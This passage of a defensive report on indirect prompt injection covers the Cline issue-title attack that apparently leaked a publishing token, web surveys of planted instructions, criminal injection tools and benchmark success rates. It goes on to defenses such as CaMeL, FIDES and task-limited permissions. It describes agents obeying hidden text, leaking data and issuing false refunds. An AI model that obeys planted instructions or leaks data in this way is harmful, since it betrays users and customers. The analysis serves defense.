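The harm was modest, since people got a program they hadn't asked for. But Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that the program, OpenClaw, can run commands, open files and browse the web. Snyk also describes a much worse possibility, in which the attacker could have published a hostile version of Cline's code-editor extension, which had more than five million installations. Cline had replaced the credentials for the extension on February 9, and its audit of every release since December 21 found no other unauthorized version.

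Cline has not brought the agent back. According to Rizwan, any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access. Cline's release jobs no longer load files from the shared cache, and staff now test that revoked credentials have stopped working.

### How the attacker got the token

Cline has confirmed that the flaw exposed the token and that an outsider later used it. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done through the agent but doesn't say that this attacker did it. Khan had noticed odd failures in the nightly release job between January 31 and February 3. They resembled the traces left by a public testing tool Khan had written. Khan considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it.

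Michael Bargury of Zenity found stronger evidence in a public archive of GitHub activity. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes a deleted issue from January 28 whose title contained a planted instruction modeled on tests Khan had run on a public copy of Cline's project. About five minutes after the issue was opened, the owner of the account that posted it closed it and changed its title to "user error". Khan denies any connection with the account.

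The same account had attacked a test project at the software company New Relic a day earlier. Bargury concludes that the account belonged to a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in the hope of a reward. The choice of a harmless package fits that explanation.

The attacker's program is gone, and none of these accounts includes a log showing the token leaving Cline's systems. Bargury still has high confidence that the account's owner took the credentials and published the package. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* is more cautious and describes an unknown actor who "reportedly exploited" the agent. The evidence that the theft went through the agent is strong but circumstantial, and the person behind it is still unknown.

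The dates also affect how much blame falls on Khan's article. Cline removed the agent on the day Khan disclosed the flaw, so anyone who got the token through the agent had almost certainly started earlier, although Snyk writes that someone exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure. If Bargury is right, the attack began 12 days before the article appeared, and the attacker learned the method from Khan's public test copy. Cline then failed to revoke the token, which left it usable for another eight days.

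### Planted text on public websites

Researchers can search the public web for planted instructions, but not private ticket queues. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They searched it for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, then grouped similar matches and reviewed them to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

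The researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. They inferred each instruction's aim from its wording and could assign an instruction more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it output nonsense | 8,894 |
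| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of these instructions are better described as self-defense than as attacks. Website operators wrote about 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl data, often to interfere with programs that copy their sites. Only 220 came from users, for example in comments, and these most closely resemble a stranger's text in a support ticket. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine were aimed at the AI system's own instructions and four at secrets. The researchers consider customer-support agents the main targets of these attempts and of another 157 instructions meant to make a system run harmful commands.

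Most of the planted text was meant for machines, and about 87% of it was invisible to a person viewing the page. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the text. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of most of the pages, and about two thirds of those copies already contained planted instructions.

The researchers chose 100 different instructions and tested whether they worked by asking 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. They presented each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial models whose size is not public. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction as an attack but still followed it.

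Models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text and in 1.1% when given its full code. The full code shows that a passage is hidden, but part of the gap arose because the code was often too long for the model, and about a fifth of the full-code runs ended in an error. The result is still relevant to Larkfield, whose import program turns web pages into plain text before an agent reads them.

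The models in these runs had no tools and only wrote summaries, so the runs didn't test whether an agent would do any damage. The count is a minimum because the search could find only known phrases, mostly in English, and Common Crawl largely misses pages behind a login, where most support tickets are.

Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers searched for common phrases, used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to influence search results, and warnings to AI systems to stay away. They also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, which were crude and mostly looked like experiments by individual website owners. They saw little of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

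Google saw the malicious category grow by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, from a low starting level of eight pages in a million. It published no counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered Google's findings together with a report that the security company Forcepoint released the same week, and described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

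### Tools for sale on criminal forums

A clearer sign of criminal interest came in the summer of 2026, when the security company Proofpoint reported on closed forums where criminals trade. Its *Notes from Underground* describes sellers offering four kinds of generator, which plant instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations or web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Tarre (2026) covered the findings on July 30 in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, and other outlets followed in August.

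The samples used familiar tricks, such as white text on a white background. In one PDF, the instruction was in a part of the file that an agent might never process, and Proofpoint doubts that it would work as intended. The calendar invitation is more worrying because the victim's software added it to the calendar automatically, so an assistant could read it before the victim accepted it. The invitation also included a command for the assistant to delete the instruction afterwards.

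None of these tools produces support tickets, but an attacker could send the emails to a support address or attach the PDFs to a ticket. The advertisements show only that the sellers expect to find buyers. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that Proofpoint had not yet found any specific attack that used the tools and described the activity as exploration and testing.

Proofpoint also mentions an earlier case that goes beyond advertising. In *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page it found with hidden instructions for AI systems that review advertisements. The instructions were meant to get the scam approved, so this was a real attempt at fraud, though a reviewing system has much less access than Marek's agent.

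### No confirmed theft through a support agent

News and web searches covering the period up to December 2026 found no confirmed case of an outsider stealing data by planting text for a help-desk, customer-record or knowledge-base agent. The searches were not exhaustive, and a case may appear in a court filing or in a report in a less widely used language. In the Cline attack, the agent sorted software issues, and the attacker took a publishing credential rather than customer records.

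Some headlines can make research demonstrations sound like real attacks. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* is about Zenity's demonstration on a copy of McKinsey's agent. Zenity also warned that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were open to similar attacks, but that number measures exposure, not actual attacks. AdExchanger reported Costello's ServiceNow attack under a headline about agents failing in the real world, but that attack was also a test.

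### Why a theft might go unrecorded

The Cline attack was discovered under unusually good conditions. The project was public, a researcher was already watching it, and StepSecurity was monitoring npm for suspicious packages. Even so, the planted title was visible for only about five minutes before its author replaced it, and Bargury recovered it only because an outside archive had saved a copy. Nobody outside Larkfield keeps a copy of its tickets. If an attacker could edit or delete a ticket after the agent had read it, the evidence might survive only in Larkfield's logs, where the theft would look like Marek's normal work.

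A victim may also record the result of an attack without its cause. The summary of the Cline security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes an unauthorized package with an added installation script. Someone counting attacks on AI agents from such summaries would miss this one. Similarly, a company that finds its customer records for sale may report a data breach and never learn that an agent sent them out.

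These gaps make the public record a poor measure, but they don't show that thefts are common. Suppose N thefts have taken place and each has an independent chance d of becoming publicly known. The chance that none has become known is

(1 − d)^N

If d, the chance that any one theft is detected and recorded, is 1%, the record has a 90% chance of being empty after 10 thefts and a 37% chance after 100. With no thefts, it is certain to be empty. When detection is poor, many thefts can go unrecorded, but an empty record is never more likely with many thefts than with few. Nobody has a good estimate of d, so an empty record can't rule out a moderate number of thefts.

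Thefts may also be rare for ordinary reasons. Proofpoint suspects that most criminals see little need to attack AI systems while tricking people still works so well. Google adds that these attacks used to be difficult and that a compromised agent often couldn't carry out the attacker's request reliably. It expects attempts to grow in number and sophistication soon, as agents become more capable and criminals use AI to lower their costs.

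## How often attacks succeed against current models

Tests can measure how often a model follows a planted instruction, though the public record can't show how many thefts went unnoticed. The results vary greatly, even for one model. The table shows attack success rates for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. One figure comes from *FrontierBreach*, a test by PromptArmor, the company that reported the Rovo leak. The others come from the *System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic published with a later model, Claude Fable 5.1.

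| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Controlling a computer through its screen, against an attacking program | 0.18% |
| Fixed attacks from public competitions, one try | 0.4% |
| Fixed attacks from public competitions, up to 15 tries | 4.8% |
| Browser tasks, with attacks prepared against an older model | 2.09% |
| Coding, against an attacking program | 2.68% |
| Long office tasks (FrontierBreach) | 10.0% |
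| Coding, against a stronger attacking program | 90.93% |

### What a test has to specify

How well a model resists attacks can depend on the task. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) never succeeded in a coding test, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface by clicking and typing.

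The attacker's knowledge and number of tries can matter even more. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, makes an attack program called Shade that improves by trial and error. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it 200 times on each scenario against newer ones. It later trained a second version for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5, the first version succeeded in 2.68% of tries and the second in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios.

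Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and each extra try increases the risk of detection.

Many tests also guarantee that the model reads the planted text. Anthropic chose its 110 browser scenarios so that the model always came across the attack. The results therefore don't account for the chance that a search never returns the planted text.

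The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. In one experiment, the first version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5, but it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios, or about 68%. The per-attempt rate is closer to the risk from one hostile ticket, and the per-scenario rate is closer to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

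Attacks may also succeed at a different rate against a product than against the model alone. Anthropic's products run probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Against the stronger version of Shade, the probes cut the attack success rate for Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

Gray Swan found that some runs labeled as tests without extended reasoning in earlier system cards had used it. Against the stronger Shade, Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 19.47% of tries with extended reasoning and 40.30% without it.

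Tests differ so much that two published success rates rarely show why one model did better than another. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time.

### FrontierBreach

FrontierBreach, which PromptArmor published in November 2026, places attacks inside long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The tasks come from GDPval, an existing set of realistic professional work. PromptArmor's software adds attacks modeled on ones its researchers found in the real world. The attacker may aim to steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission, and a fixed check determines whether the attack succeeded.

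The table shows ten of the 22 models, with the margins that PromptArmor gives for 95% confidence.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
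| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error are too wide to rank models with similar results. GPT-6 Astra may be no safer than Claude Fable 5.2, for example. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 is probably real, and both certainly differ from Grok 4.5. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the first 21 models, before PromptArmor added Gemini 4 Carbon.

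Newer models usually resisted attacks better than their predecessors. The attack success rate fell from 33.3% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% with GPT-6 Astra, and from 91.4% to 33.3% between Grok 4.5 and 4.7. But it rose from 31.4% to 50.0% with the newer version of Moonshot's Kimi, more than the margins of error can explain. A company that upgrades its agent's model can't assume the new one will resist attacks better.

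All 22 rates match multiples of 1/210, so PromptArmor probably scored about 210 trials per model. The leaderboard is also labeled "k=5". If that means five runs of each of 42 cases, the real uncertainty is larger than the margins of error suggest, because those margins are close to what 210 independent trials would give, and five runs of one case will often end the same way. If it means that a case counted as a success when any of five tries succeeded, the success rate for a single try is lower than the published rate.

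PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort, and results might differ at other settings. The company sells AI security services, which gives it a reason to publish high success rates. It advertises FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark in which any attack works on Gemini 4 Carbon. Choosing attacks for their strength helps find weaknesses, but those attacks don't represent what strangers usually write in support tickets.

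### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

The fixed attacks in Anthropic's system card come from public competitions in which people tried to mislead agents. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government center and several model developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, all chosen because they worked on many models. Attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one try and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 tries, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

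Fable 5.1's remaining failures were mostly in tasks where it controlled a computer through the screen. In tasks that used ordinary tools, which are the closest to the work of Marek's agent, the attack success rate was 0.0% even with 15 tries. FrontierBreach reports a rate of 10.0% for the newer Fable 5.2. PromptArmor's tasks are longer and its attacks are different, but the two tests differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap.

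Competition attacks also work best on the models that competitors targeted. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that weren't targeted, which makes the comparison fairer but excludes some older models.

Fable 5.1's coding results also show that a published attack success rate may not describe a single model. Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. The published attack success rate was 9.26%, but no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the test with the stronger Shade, the published rate was 56.87%, but again no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The requests Fable 5.1 answered may have been easier to handle, since the classifier had removed the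 ones that looked most dangerous.

Later models seem to have kept or extended these gains. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card.

Support desks handle many routine requests, so many will prefer a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for quick, repetitive work, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in resisting adaptive attackers. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it controlled a computer through the screen. An agent using ordinary tools would avoid much of that weakness.

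OpenAI's published figures are harder to compare with these. According to VentureBeat, the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gives a single robustness score for known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. The score was 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. These scores would correspond to failure rates of 3.7% and 0.2%. At the time, Anthropic was testing four kinds of environment with an attacker that rewrote its attacks.

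OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models scored too close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests for the tests to tell the models apart. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, the automated attacker that also produced the self-copying text in emails and files, partly to find weaknesses that those tests no longer revealed.

Comparisons over time can also mislead. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of tries against Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and 2.09% against Opus 5 in September. The September test had 110 environments instead of 129, and it used attacks that Anthropic had prepared against Opus 4.7. Some of the drop probably reflects a better model, but the change in the test makes it impossible to say how much.

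### Gray Swan's public tracker

In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison of models, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, the chance of compromise across 15 attacks was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude models ranked close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, at 94.3%, and models with downloadable weights were generally more vulnerable than closed ones.

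The tracker and FrontierBreach rank the two Gemini models in opposite order, which is unsurprising given such small differences. Both rank Google's newest models among the most resistant, and the two results together are better evidence of this than either alone.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions, but it also works for the industry it tests. Anthropic uses Gray Swan's attacking program, and Gray Swan developed a separate set of safety tests with Nvidia. An Nvidia model still came last in the public tests.

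### Older benchmarks and customer service

Many of the defense results in earlier sections come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that helped researchers compare defenses on the same office-style tasks. However, a low score on its standard attack is weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed. Han and colleagues achieved a higher success rate with a more persuasive attack, and Wen and colleagues found that the success rate also depends on when the hostile text arrives.

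Anthropic warns that testing against any fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar wording and still be vulnerable to new attacks. Fixed sets are still useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness.

Few tests resemble a support desk. Liu used attacks on τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, to test detectors rather than to measure how often an agent would obey the planted instructions, and CRM-Agent-Bench measures ordinary mistakes. A company could test for both by planting instructions in realistic tickets and checking the final state of every record, including those of customers unrelated to the request.

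Such a test would also have to run for more than one session, because one agent might save a false refund rule on Monday and another might apply it on Thursday. In a survey of 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026, Chu found that none of the benchmarks covered attacks that build up across sessions. Trojan Hippo Bench does test such attacks, but on a personal email assistant.

### One hundred hostile tickets

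Suppose the attacker files 100 hostile tickets at Larkfield, and each has an independent 2.4% chance of success, the FrontierBreach rate for Gemini 4 Carbon. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.024)^100 = 1 − 0.976^100 ≈ 0.91

or about 91%. A model that stops nearly 98% of attacks could therefore still fail against someone who keeps trying. But the result is very sensitive to the starting rate. At the lower end of PromptArmor's margin, 0.2%, the chance is 18%, and at the upper end, 4.6%, it is 99%.

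Larkfield also can't treat 2.4% as the chance that an attack in one of its own tickets will succeed, because the figure is an average over PromptArmor's tasks, tools and attacks. Marek's agent has different tools and a gate that holds refunds for approval. A stranger's attack may be weaker than PromptArmor's, though an attacker who studied Larkfield's help pages might write a stronger one.

The assumption of independence is a separate problem. Suppose a benchmark contains m scenarios, and a single try succeeds with probability p_i in scenario i. After n tries in each scenario, the expected share with at least one success is

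1 − (1/m) Σ (1 − p_i)^n

where Σ means adding up the terms for all m scenarios. This share is highest when every scenario is equally vulnerable, which gives the 91% above. At the other extreme, 2.4% of scenarios might fail every time and the rest never. The average for a single try would still be 2.4%, but so would the share after 100 tries, because repeating an attack would gain nothing. A rate of 2.4% is consistent with both cases and with anything between them.

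Anthropic's results fall between these extremes. If every try had an independent 2.68% chance of success, 200 tries would succeed at least once in more than 99% of coding scenarios on average, but Shade succeeded in only 27 of the 40 against Opus 5. Attacks on the older Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% with 200, a level that independent tries would have reached after about eight. Assuming independence is more accurate over a few tries. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try and 33.6% with ten, close to the 38% expected if tries were independent.

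Larkfield's attacker would see a similar pattern. If the attacker sends 99 near-copies of a ticket, they will probably succeed or fail as the original did. For example, if the agent ignores the original because its instructions forbid opening other customers' records, it will probably ignore the copies too. An attacker who learns from the agent's replies can improve each new ticket, which makes at least one success more likely than a fixed success rate would predict. But a large batch of strange tickets is easier to notice, and Marek may close the account before the agent reads most of them.

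Gray Swan retested 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. An attacker who finds wording that defeats a strong model can therefore reuse it on many support desks, even if those desks run different models.

Larkfield would learn more by attacking a copy of Marek's agent with the same tools, articles and gate. Even if n independent tries all failed, the upper limit of the success rate at 95% confidence would be about 3/n. After 300 failures, the limit is 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

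## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Testing can't prove that Marek's agent will never obey a planted instruction, so Larkfield has to plan for the case where the model obeys one and outputs a harmful tool call. Only the software around the model can then prevent the harm. This software can be ordinary code, which applies the same rules however a ticket is worded.

### Rights that fit the task

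Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its job requires. Marek's agent falls far short of this, because it has all of Marek's rights whatever it is doing. Under the rule that David C passes on, reading a ticket would cut those rights to the ones that Marek and the ticket's author share. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends another approach, which limits each tool to what both the user and the current task allow:

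A_allowed = A_user ∩ A_task

where A_task is the set of actions that the current job needs. The table compares the three rules.

| While working on ticket 4131, may the agent... | Marek's rights | Rights that Marek and the customer share | Marek's rights, limited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| open Ines's ticket 4127? | Yes | No | No |
| read the payments of the customer who filed 4131? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
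| search the internal repair guides? | Yes | No | Yes |
| issue that customer a refund? | Yes | No | Only if the job includes refunds |
| email an unrelated address? | Yes | No | No |

Limiting the agent to the customer's access rights stops the theft, but it also prevents the agent from doing much, since customers can't read the internal guides. The task limit stops the same theft and keeps the guides available to the agent.

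Larkfield's software has to set the task's limits before the model reads the ticket. When Marek clicks on ticket 4131, the software could issue a temporary key that allows access only to that ticket, its owner's account and the help articles, and permits one reply. If the model chose the limits after reading the ticket, the planted text could lead it to choose wider ones.

The protection weakens as jobs get broader. If Marek asks the agent to find every customer with blank invoices, the key has to open hundreds of tickets. The limit also doesn't prevent harm within the task, such as a wrong answer to the customer or a refund that the job allows but the customer isn't owed.

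### One model reads and another plans

Larkfield could also keep the ticket's text away from the planning model, which chooses the actions. A separate model with no tools would read the ticket and fill in a form with two fields, the problem type (from a list of ten) and whether the customer wants a refund. Ordinary code would check both answers and pass them to the planning model. Simon Willison proposed this kind of arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern.

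The form has 10 × 2 = 20 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, which is too little for an instruction to open ticket 4127. The attacker can still influence which of the 20 values the planning model gets, for example by making the reading model report a refund request.

The form also leaves out much of what honest customers write. If Ines mentions that her invoices went blank after she changed browsers, neither field can record it. Larkfield could add a free-text field for details, but that field could also carry the planted instruction.

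AgentSys, a design by Wen and colleagues that uses subordinate agents to handle outside data, allows such text fields. Before each tool call, the main agent declares the fields it wants back and their types. A temporary subordinate agent then extracts them from the result without seeing the user's request or the earlier conversation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field can still carry the attacker's words. The code checks only that the subordinate agent's answer is a valid JSON object (a standard data format), so the declared fields guide the answer but aren't strictly enforced.

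A worker can call further tools. When one of those calls could change something, another model compares it with the user's request and earlier calls. That model never sees the raw tool results, so it doesn't read planted text directly, though the arguments of a proposed call might contain some of it. If the model rejects the call, AgentSys removes apparent instructions from the tool result and tries again. These extra checks still depend on models, so the low attack rates Wen and colleagues measured in tests are not guarantees.

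### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a firmer guarantee. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains, a planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data the tools return, and writes a complete Python program before any tool runs. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks which data each value came from and can check every tool call against a policy before making it.

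If Marek asks for a reply to ticket 4131 based on the help articles, the program might have five steps.

1. Read ticket 4131 and store its text.
2. Ask the second model to name the problem in the ticket.
3. Search the articles for that problem.
4. Ask the second model to draft an answer from the ticket and the articles.
5. Post the draft as a reply to ticket 4131.

No step in the program opens ticket 4127. The planted request reaches the second model in steps 2 and 4, but that model's output cannot add a step. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that only trusted input, here Marek's request and the tool descriptions, determines which sequences of tool calls are possible.

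Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If Marek says only "deal with ticket 4131", the planning model may write a branch that issues a refund when the customer asks for one, and the attacker can then trigger it by asking for a refund. Planted text can also distort the draft in step 4. CaMeL's policies reduce some of the remaining risk by checking the data in each call, for example by blocking an email that would send private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

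Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their demonstration, a user asked the agents to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, a second summarized the results and a third sent the message. The database contained a planted instruction, which never reached the first two agents' planning models. But the second agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's plan then included an extra email sending the applicants' details to an outside address.

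The researchers call this boundary laundering, and it could happen at Larkfield if one agent passed a ticket summary to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the second agent's planner receives the instruction but not the data. Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defense. The demonstration and the explanation of the fix are therefore better evidence for multi-CaMeL than the 0.0% success rate.

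### FIDES labels data by source and reader

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the agent change its plan as it goes. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. In FIDES, one label records whether the data is trusted and another lists who may read it. When the agent derives a text z from two pieces of data x and y, the labels combine as

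readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and z is trusted only if both x and y are. A summary of Ines's ticket and the attacker's ticket is therefore untrusted, and only Larkfield's staff may read it.

Code checks two rules before a tool call. The first allows an action with consequences, such as a refund, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to act or the details of the action. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient has permission to read it. A company can require either rule or both for each tool. It can also relax the first rule so that a message may contain untrusted text, as long as no untrusted data influenced the decision to send it or the choice of recipient.

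An ordinary agent would lose most of its tools as soon as it read a ticket. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only their names. The model can pass a variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but then everything it does next counts as influenced by untrusted data.

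FIDES can also account for how much information an answer can carry. A policy might allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted ticket to guide an action but block free text from doing so. The same reasoning applies to Larkfield's 20-value form.

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its rules switched off and none with them on, so hiding the text wasn't enough by itself. The proof behind FIDES covers direct copying of private data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions, such as whether it sent a message. The proof also depends on correct labels, and it doesn't guarantee that the isolated model is reliable. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tricks this model into producing an empty summary.

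### One policy worked through

Larkfield could write a policy of its own for ticket 4131: if the context contains a customer's text and another customer's data, the agent may not write to a record that the first customer can read. Let T be the set of customers whose text is in the context, D the set of customers whose private data is in it, and R(r) the set of customers who can read record r. The gate blocks a write to r if there is a customer w such that

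w ∈ T, w ∈ R(r) and D contains someone other than w

Marek asks the agent to deal with ticket 4131, and the model obeys the planted request.

| Step | T | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ticket 4131 | Attacker | Attacker | The gate allows it, since the agent is only reading |
| Open ticket 4127 | Attacker, Ines | Attacker, Ines | The gate allows it, since the agent is only reading |
| Reply to ticket 4131 | Attacker, Ines | Attacker, Ines | The gate blocks it |

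The gate blocks the reply because the context contains both the attacker's text and Ines's data, and the attacker can read the reply. The attacker has fooled the model, but Ines's data stays inside Larkfield. The gate doesn't need to detect the attack or inspect the reply's wording, so it would also block a paraphrase or translation of her ticket.

The policy also blocks legitimate work. Suppose Ines reports her blank invoices and the agent finds a solved ticket in which changing one browser setting fixed the same problem for a florist. Once the agent has opened that ticket, it can't send Ines the advice, even though the advice contains nothing private. ServiceNow's workflow routinely searches for similar resolved incidents, so a desk that worked this way would constantly run into the policy. Marek could send the advice himself, or Larkfield could keep fixes in articles without customer details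 and have the agent search those instead.

The attacker can also exploit a loophole by opening a second free trial, filing a harmless ticket from it, and changing the planted text in ticket 4131 to instruct the agent to write Ines's report into the second ticket. If the agent can write there without reading the ticket first, the second account isn't in T, and the policy allows the write. The second FIDES rule closes this loophole because it allows a write only if everyone who can read the record is allowed to read all the data in the context, regardless of who wrote the text. The second account isn't allowed to read Ines's data, so the write fails. Larkfield would have to apply the rule to email too, by treating the recipient's inbox as a record.

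Neither rule stops the false refund claim, because the internal article that contains it has no customer label. When Ines asks about a failed payment, the agent reads her ticket and the article and tells her that her refund needs no approval. The only private data in the context is hers, so both rules allow the reply. The rules also don't cover writes that no customer can read, so a planted instruction could still make the agent damage an internal record. Limiting the agent's rights to those the task requires would prevent that damage, but the agent would still give Ines the wrong answer.

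### The cost in completed tasks

Wen and colleagues compared several designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Design | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| IsolateGPT, which runs each application in its own sandbox | 6.25% | 0.00% |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 0.00% |
| Progent, which applies a policy to each tool call | 63.42% | 7.17% |
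| AgentSys | 64.36% | 0.78% |

IsolateGPT had a perfect security score but completed almost no tasks, and an agent that does almost nothing is easy to secure. CaMeL also had a perfect score but completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Wen and colleagues, who built AgentSys, ran the competing systems themselves, so others may get better results from those systems.

CaMeL lowers task success less when the model is stronger. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an agent delegates professional tasks to four others, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered success for those two by another 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the plan was already final when the agent saw data showing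 that an extra action was needed. The planning model also has to know the format of every tool's output in advance, so someone has to document it.

FIDES reduced task completion by a similar amount with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
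| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with labels and rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables restored much of the performance lost to the rules, except in travel, where the rules had blocked little and the model often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, which was better at reasoning, FIDES's travel result rose from 41% to 68%.

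The banking column is the most relevant to Larkfield. Many of its tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocked them as intended. A better model can't fix this, because the rules forbid the task itself. Much support work has the same form, since Marek wants the agent to read a ticket and do some of what the customer asks.

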